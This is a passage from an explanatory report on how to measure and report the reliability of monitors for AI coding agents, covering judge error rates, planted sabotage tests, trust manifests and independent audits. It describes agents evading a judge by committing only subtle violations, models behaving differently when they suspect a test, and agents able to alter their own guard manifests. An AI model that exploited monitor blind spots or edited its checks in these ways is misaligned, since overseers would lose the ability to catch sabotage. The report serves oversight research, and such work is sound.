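Prediction-powered inference, an alternative to the Rogan–Gladen formula, subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled cases from its flag rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method gives more precise estimates than the formula when the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases under study.

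Prediction-powered inference gives a wrong estimate when the labeled sessions are not chosen at random. In the company's calibration set of 200 sessions, the experts found 50 violations. The judge flagged 40 of those and 3 acceptable sessions, so its average error is (43 − 50)/200, or −3.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from the 3% flag rate gives an estimated violation rate of 6.5%, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 1.3%. The company should therefore use prediction-powered inference if it labels random sessions, and the Rogan–Gladen formula if it adds planted violations.

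Neither method is safe if the judge's accuracy changes. Lee and colleagues consider stable error rates realistic because evaluators usually run the same judge with the same instructions on both sets. But error rates can also change when the judged material does. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a judge grade answers to biology questions by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind. The 95% interval for that corrected estimate, from 19 to 49 points behind, excluded the true difference.

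The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before sharing a calibration set between them. For the billing company, that means labelling new sessions whenever it switches coding agents.

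The correction also can't help when the judging stage never flags anything. In one batch of 100 conversations from the coffee-ordering agent, the pipeline's final check flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The flag rate and sensitivity were therefore zero and the specificity was one, so the formula divides zero by zero.

### Why a judge can't replace most of the labels

Labels are expensive, so developers hope that a few labels combined with many judge verdicts can replace a large set of labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives.

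The limit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. At best, a correction is worth as much as multiplying the number of labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. The multiplier is then at most 2.

Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge is right about 900 of the answers and wrong about 100. Even if the judge flags all 50 wrong answers, it also flags 100 correct ones, so two thirds of its flags are false. Somebody still has to label many answers to find out how many flags are correct.

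This is a particular problem for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Developers also have the least experience with these models and most need cheap evaluation for them. In experiments with 2024 models, Dorner and colleagues found that the multiplier usually stayed below 2, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the evaluated model. It clearly exceeded 2 when leading models judged a much weaker one.

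The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task. An accountant can check a billing total without being able to repair the software, and checking might be easier for a language model too. But in oversight, the evaluated model's "success rate" is the share of its sessions that are acceptable. In the example with a 3% flag rate, that share is about 98.7%, and the judge is right about only 97.8% of all sessions, so the limit applies. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels is low enough (ρ² is about 0.26) that even unlimited verdicts would save only about a quarter of the labels.

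In Lee and colleagues' analysis, if 1% of sessions contain violations, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 99% before the corrected estimate beats labelling the same number of random sessions.

These results concern the estimate of how often an agent misbehaves. Even if a judge saves the company little labelling, it is still valuable to the reviewer on duty if it catches 80% of individual violations.

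### Modelling the judge's errors

Other researchers try to learn more from few labels by making assumptions about how judges err. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, treat each score as the result of several effects added together:

tendency to score high = average + effect of the grader + effect of the evaluated model

Researchers can add terms to the statistical model for answer length, individual questions, or a grader's tendency to favour particular AI models. The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a broad range of plausible values for each effect and narrows it using the data. It can show, for example, that a judge gives lower scores than people do on average, or that it favours answers from its own model family. It also shares information among graders of the same type, which helps when each person has labelled only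 a few cases.

The method can only find effects that someone has included in the formula. If the judge does badly on weakened tests but the formula has no term for that kind of violation, the average will hide the weakness. Dubois and colleagues also treat human scores as a form of ground truth, so if all the experts make the same mistake, the resulting disagreement will appear to come from the judge. Their examples use simulated data, which shows how to apply the method but not how well it works on real judges.

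*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. The method picks the combination that makes the observed labels and verdicts most likely, but allows only error rates within a range calculated from the labelled cases. For a judge that flagged 40 of 50 violations, the allowed sensitivity would be roughly 72% to 85%.

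The range is a 75% interval, so it should miss the real value about a quarter of the time. When it does, the estimate can be biased, and collecting more verdicts won't remove the bias. The advantage of the method is that its estimates vary less from sample to sample. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe replies, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly as much as 10% more labels would. A version that groups cases by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

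Dubois and colleagues' method therefore suits a company that wants to know why its judge disagrees with people. Shen and colleagues' method suits one that wants a better estimate of the violation rate, but it needs error rates that are stable, at least within each group of cases. Shen and colleagues show that when violations are rare, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate biases the estimate most. At a violation rate of 1%, it causes about 99 times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity.

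### What sampling can't reach

Some violations are too rare to collect. If experts read 300 random sessions that the judge passed and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passed sessions contain one. Among 100,000 passed sessions, almost 1,000 could still contain a violation the judge missed.

Researchers have developed ways to estimate how often rare failures occur without waiting for them to happen. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) splits a small probability into a product of larger ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might require passing six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the stage before. A researcher can estimate each of these larger probabilities from a modest sample. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) labels 1,024 outputs under conditions where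 failures are more common, then uses them to calculate the failure rate under normal conditions. With the same number of labels, direct sampling would find no failures in most of the paper's cases.

These methods still need a way to recognise a failure. In part of the ALE study, researchers ran tests on the generated code to see whether it failed. The billing company has no program that can decide whether an edit to a test was acceptable.

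Engineers usually test a judge with planted violations instead of real ones. For example, an engineer takes a real session, replaces a correct test with a weakened one, and checks whether the judge flags it. The engineer knows the right label and can make as many cases as the budget allows. But the measured sensitivity, the share of planted violations the judge catches, depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the judge catches 95% of blatant violations and 40% of subtle ones. If 80% of the planted violations are blatant, its measured sensitivity is 84%. If 80% of the real ones are subtle, its real sensitivity is 51%. An agent that has learned what the judge misses could lower that to 40% by committing only subtle violations.

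Reporting sensitivity separately for each kind of violation reduces this problem. It doesn't help with kinds that nobody thought to plant, or with clues that a violation was planted. For instance, if an engineer plants a weakened test, the edit may not match the agent's earlier reasoning, and the judge may react to that mismatch instead of the weakened test.

Experts can't label every case either. They may lack the time or knowledge to tell whether an agent's complicated change was a repair or sabotage. Even rare labelling mistakes matter when violations are rare. If 1% of randomly sampled sessions contain violations, and experts recognise all of them but also wrongly label 1% of acceptable sessions as violations, about half of the "violations" in the calibration set will be acceptable sessions. A judge with a real sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% would have a measured sensitivity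 of 41% on that set.

Using language models as labellers doesn't solve this. Crayton used one model's labels as the reference and a second model to check them, but warns that neither provides ground truth.

An agent may also behave differently during a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that, in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The difference doesn't prove that suspicion caused the safer behaviour. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where the correct response might be to refuse, but still carried out the instruction.

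Experiments that manipulate models' awareness of being tested have had mixed results. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions in one study, but had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models in another. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

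The violations collected in the billing company's staged tests may be fewer or cruder than those in real work. Sessions from real work aren't staged, but they contain too few known violations to measure sensitivity well.

### Which claims a company can measure today

The company can measure how often its judge flags acceptable sessions from the current agent, because such sessions are plentiful and experts can label most of them. If the judge passes about 98% of acceptable sessions (its specificity), a sample of 1,500 gives an estimate accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points. The company can also measure the judge's sensitivity to each kind of violation it knows how to plant, and check whether new instructions have made the judge much worse at catching them. Finally, it can estimate an upper limit on the share of passed sessions that contain violations experts would recognise, although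 showing that this share is tiny requires reading a great many sessions.

Nobody can currently measure what share of all real sabotage a judge catches, because the total includes undiscovered sabotage. Nor can anyone measure its accuracy on cases that experts can't label, or on an agent that hides its misbehaviour only outside tests. If the judge flags 40 of 50 planted weakened tests, the company can reasonably claim that the judge catches at least two thirds of weakened tests like those. It can't claim that the judge catches 80% of all sabotage, even if it plants another thousand weakened tests.

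## How should the remaining trust be reported?

The billing company has proofs for two stages, an exhaustive test for a third, and an error rate for its judge that applies only to violations like the ones the company planted. Its sales team would probably shorten this to "formally verified monitoring". A customer who reads that phrase couldn't tell which stages have proofs or how much sabotage the company would miss. Several researchers have designed formats that make such omissions harder.

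### Listing what is still trusted

Philipp, whose AI agents built verified checkers for solvers' answers, gives every program a trust manifest, which lists what a user still has to trust, with a reason for each entry. The list includes every place where the proof tool accepts something without proof, every unproved parser, the code that prints verdicts, and every tool whose output nobody checks. In one entry, Philipp discloses that nobody has tested whether two of the parsers read the same text the same way, a gap that affects 16 of 3,726 solver queries.

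A program compares the manifest with the code and stops the build if they differ. This comparison mainly covers skipped proofs, so it probably wouldn't detect a parser that someone forgot to list. When Philipp planted four hidden bypasses, the program missed two. One was in a type of file that it didn't scan, and the other was an instruction split across two lines, which the program checked separately. It now catches both, but an agent could still alter the manifest with a Python script, because the guards run under the agents' own user account.

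Koomullil proposes an assurance card that accompanies each answer from a language-model system. The card has one of four verdicts:

- Certified: every required check passed.
- Partial: the card names the steps that nobody verified.
- Residue: the system removed the claims it couldn't certify and lists them.
- Abstain: the system gives no answer and states why.

Koomullil also labels each formal claim in the paper by how far its proof has got. "Compiled" means Lean has checked the claim, and "specified" means it is precise but not yet in Lean. Other claims are "architecturally enforced" (the program's structure imposes them) or "conjectural". The card is only "specified", and its two worked examples use invented numbers.

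The most useful part of the scheme is that it sorts assumptions into four groups: Lean's basic axioms, standard mathematics not yet available to Lean in the right form, cryptographic assumptions, and judgments by models or people. Programmers can eventually replace the mathematical and cryptographic assumptions with proofs, so a busy reader should start with the judgments, which are easy to miss in an unsorted list.

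The card gives the share of an answer that the retrieved documents support, but it has no field for the error rate of the model that scored this support or the date that model was last tested. Koomullil's schedule calls for retesting the support scores every month and whenever the scoring model changes, but someone who sees only the card can't tell whether the company followed that schedule.

According to *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, Red Sky Alliance's summary of the research, Kobeissi recommends that publishers of verified software provide a machine-readable list of the modules, properties and processor types for which they have completed proofs. Publishers should also run every proof after each change and state limitations as prominently as strengths.

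Cryspen's experience shows why the list has to come from the build. Bhargavan writes that the company carefully documents which modules and properties it has proved. But Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports that the status list had "yes" in every column for the module whose slow proofs the build skipped, while the header of the module's file had the weaker label "Lax". Programmers can reduce this risk by marking the boundary in the code, as *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes for Microsoft's SymCrypt library, which uses a "verify" label.

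Kobeissi also compared Cryspen with AWS and found the same kinds of gap in both companies' cryptographic code. However, Red Sky Alliance reports that AWS checks its proofs automatically after every change and states that they cover only portions of its libraries. That statement is far more careful than AWS's marketing of Automated Reasoning checks.

### What reporting standards ask about automated graders

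The formats above were mostly made for proofs. For measured error rates, the closest format is in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Language models grade many of these tests, and three of the criteria require the developer to name the grading model and any changes to it, describe the grading instructions and process, and disclose whether anyone compared the model's grades with those of experts or another automated grader.

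For full credit on the comparison, the developer also has to give a measure of agreement. In an invented example, three microbiologists regrade 192 of 1,920 answers, and their grades correlate at about 0.8 with the model's. This is much better than no comparison, but it doesn't show how many dangerous answers the model missed. An oversight report needs to give the model's sensitivity and specificity separately.

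A developer who never validated the grader can also get full credit by briefly explaining why, so a perfect score on these criteria is no evidence that the grader works. This scoring is still defensible, because McCaslin and colleagues assess the quality of the reporting, not of the test, and the explanation tells readers that nobody checked the grader.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the 23 criteria went unmet in all three reports, including the requirement to state what result would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23, and Google's 5 of 19. All three reports came out before the standard did,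 and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were unusually detailed, so these figures don't show how many developers comply now.

One of their examples shows why a score should be reported with its test conditions. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one correct choice per question. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, which requires finding all the correct choices, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

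A larger audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the audit looked for. Much of the data was collected automatically from public databases, so the audit may have missed some details that developers published elsewhere.

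US guidance is still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until March 31, 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft contains voluntary practices for choosing, running and reporting tests. A companion publication, NIST AI 800-3, presents statistical methods for calculating a result's uncertainty. In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on a further draft, including from procurement specialists and others who use evaluation reports.

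The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated tests and notes that language models often grade them. But a company that follows only voluntary guidance can still withhold its judge's error rate.

### A report for the billing pipeline

The billing company could combine these ideas in one table, but it first needs words with fixed meanings. The *Trust boundary and review guide* that a16z crypto wrote for the cryptographic software Jolt uses "proven", "checked", "tested" and "trusted". The company also needs "measured", for stages that have an error rate.

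Suppose it planted 50 weakened tests in October. The judge flagged 40 of them, all 40 alerts arrived, and the reviewers recognised 36. All the numbers and dates in the table are invented.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Figure (95% interval) | Holds if | Void if | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The log shows every file the agent changed | Tested | 300 of 300 sessions complete (at most 1% incomplete) | The agent uses only the tools in the test | The agent gets a new tool | 4 Aug 2026 |
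| Parsing | The parser loses nothing | Proved | Every well-formed line | The log writer handles line breaks in file names, and the compiler is correct | The parser or log format changes, or the build skips the proof | 3 Dec 2026 |
| Hard rules | The code flags a record if and only if it breaks a listed rule | Proved | Every parsed record | The lists of folders and hosts are right, and the compiler is correct | The code changes, or the build skips the proof | 3 Dec 2026 |
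| LLM judge | It flags weakened tests | Measured on planted cases | 40 of 50, or 80% (67–89%) | Real cases resemble the planted ones | The judge, its instructions or the coding agent changes | 12 Oct 2026 |
| LLM judge | It passes acceptable sessions | Measured on random sessions | 147 of 150, or 98% (94–99%) | The experts' labels are right | The judge, its instructions or the coding agent changes | 12 Oct 2026 |
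| Routing | Every alert that should go out reaches a reviewer | Tested on all inputs, and delivery on planted cases | 202 of 202 decisions right; 40 of 40 alerts arrived (at most 7% lost) | Unreadable scores go to a person | The routing code or alert system changes | 12 Oct 2026 |
| Human review | Reviewers recognise weakened tests | Measured on planted cases | 36 of 40, or 90% (77–96%) | Reviewers get at most 200 alerts a day | The number of alerts rises, or new reviewers start | 12 Oct 2026 |
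| Whole pipeline | The company notices weakened tests | Measured on planted cases | 36 of 50, or 72% (58–83%) | All the conditions above hold | Any row above becomes void | 12 Oct 2026 |
| Whole pipeline | The company notices other sabotage that breaks no hard rule | Assumed | None | Unknown | Unknown | Never |

"Formally verified monitoring" is true of two of these nine rows. It leaves out that the company missed 14 of the 50 weakened tests and has never tested whether it would notice other kinds of sabotage. The phrase is also misleading because most people would take "monitoring" to mean deciding whether the agent misbehaved, which is the part without a proof. The company could instead write, "In October we caught 36 of 50 planted weakened tests. We have not tested for other sabotage."

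The column of voiding conditions may be the most valuable. Suppose the company gave its agent a web browser on December 1. The capture test from August no longer applies, because nobody has checked whether the log records what the agent does in the browser. The 72% doesn't apply to sessions that use the browser either, even though the judge hasn't changed.

Software could enforce part of this, as in Philipp's build. It could compare the current judge, instructions and tool list with the tested versions, and mark a row as void when they differ. But it couldn't detect that real violations had become subtler than the planted ones.

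### Whether to give one overall number

A regulator eventually has to approve or reject the system. A single figure, such as "95% confident that the company would notice sabotage", would make that decision easier. Regulators could set a threshold in advance, and managers could compare two systems or decide whether more testing is worth the cost. Safety researchers have therefore proposed many ways to calculate overall confidence from the confidence in each part of a safety case.

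Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). They found that proponents usually supported a technique with a worked example that gave a plausible result, and seldom with an experiment or a historical study. Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques can also give implausible results, and concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

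Averaging the success rates of a pipeline's stages can overstate how well the whole pipeline works. Suppose four of the billing company's six stages are perfect, the judge succeeds 80% of the time and the reviewer 90%. The average is 95%, but the company catches only 72% of violations (80% of 90%). If engineers then count the parser as ten proved functions instead of one stage, the average rises to 98% even though the pipeline hasn't improved.

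The problem with multiplying confidence levels is that it makes a more detailed safety case look worse. Five claims with 95% confidence each give 77% overall. If the writer splits each claim into two and again assigns 95% to each, the result falls to 60%. The techniques that Graydon and Holloway reviewed are more sophisticated, but someone must still choose how to divide the argument and what numbers to start with.

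Koomullil objects that nobody can combine the claims' separate probabilities without knowing whether the claims tend to fail together. Koomullil's card therefore reports many separate values, and each organisation publishes its own policy for accepting a card. One example policy, for clinical use, requires evidence for at least 95% of an answer and a card less than a day old. Another, for answering questions inside a company, requires evidence for 70% of an answer and allows a card to be 30 days old. The policy still reduces these values to a single decision, but readers can see which thresholds produced it.

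Later work gives calculated confidence a smaller role. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single measurement can capture confidence. They still calculate probabilities for claims, but only alongside a logically sound argument and a list of residual doubts.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried this approach on a safety case about cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on confidence, though trying could improve the case. They also used language models instead of an expert panel to estimate the probabilities, which adds another judgment stage that someone would have to test.

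The 72% in the billing company's table is also an overall number, but it avoids most of these problems because it comes from counting what happened to 50 planted violations. Nobody had to choose a formula, and another team could repeat the test. It covers less than a regulator would like, so the company should always report it with the last row of the table.

### Who can check the report

Anyone with the code and the right tools can check a proof. Koomullil estimates that rechecking a certificate takes less than a second and doesn't require access to the language model. According to Red Sky Alliance, Kobeissi's method for auditing verified libraries needs only text-editing and command-line tools. The auditor finds the code that the proofs don't cover, compares the specification with the published standard, confirms that the build runs the proofs, and checks the marketing against the results.

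This works even when the developer objects. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, but Symbolic Software could still copy the public code and find more faults. flyingpenguin quotes Bhargavan as later admitting that "we did not do great with these advisories", meaning the public warnings about these vulnerabilities.

An outsider can't check the judge this way, because they would need the transcripts, which may contain customers' data and company secrets, and usually access to the judge. Independent measurements are rare even for ordinary benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. So a second measurement is worth having even if the company is honest.

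In late 2026, two AI companies gave outside assessors more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR employees had access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

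In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreed scope of each assessment could matter as much as the redactions, because an assessor allowed to examine only the routing code can't report that the judge misses weakened tests.

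METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. The reason is legitimate, but readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

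METR's conclusion is still worth much more than Anthropic's word, partly because METR could disagree in public. It said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

That assessment was about the speed of research, so it doesn't show how well Anthropic's monitors work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also includes guidance on assessing whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, which is much closer to what the billing company's table reports. Outside checks are far from standard. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that they sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

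As a compromise, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give sensitive details to an independent third party and publish a statement from that party. For the billing company, an assessor could plant their own 50 weakened tests and publish how many the reviewers recognised. The count would reveal little about the transcripts or the judge's instructions, so the company would have little reason to redact it. If the company did redact something, the assessor should say what kind of evidence is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it.

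### How disclosure fails

A complete list can be too long to be useful. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reports that the proof libraries behind Cryspen's tool hax accept 113 operations without a definition that the prover can examine. Few readers would pick out the entry for rotating the bits of a number, a basic step in the ChaCha20 cipher. The libraries specify only that the result is a 32-bit number, so the prover would accept a weak cipher that rotates by 15 places instead of 16.

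It would help to sort entries by how much harm an error could cause and to give different readers different views. Reuel and colleagues offer one view for researchers and another for policymakers. They also fill in much of their documentation automatically, because developers have been slow to adopt forms and checklists they must complete by hand.

Figures also go out of date. Bhargavan calls proofs "living artifacts" because a change to the code can invalidate them. Koomullil's card has an expiry date, but the check that its verdict matches its other fields doesn't include that date. An expired card can still read "Certified", and is rejected only if the user's policy requires it. The judge's figures are likely to be older than the proofs, because updating them sometimes requires new labels from experts.

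The most deceptive failure is an untested assumption that everyone can see. Symbolic Software built an example with Ed25519, a common digital signature method. The standard requires a program to set a particular bit of the secret key to 0. The example program mistakenly sets it to 1, and the next line tells the prover to assume it is 0. Because that assumption contradicts the code, the prover accepts every later claim about the function.

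A manifest would list this assumption, but a reader who knew the standard would find it reasonable and miss the mistake. Signing a message and verifying the signature wouldn't reveal the mistake either, but a test that checked the bit would.

The billing company's assumption that real weakened tests resemble the planted ones also sounds reasonable, and the company can test it a little using violations it discovers in other ways, such as through customer complaints about wrong bills. If ten weakened tests turn up this way and the judge had flagged only three, the company should withdraw the 80% figure, because a judge that really caught 80% of such cases would do that badly less than once in 1,000 times.
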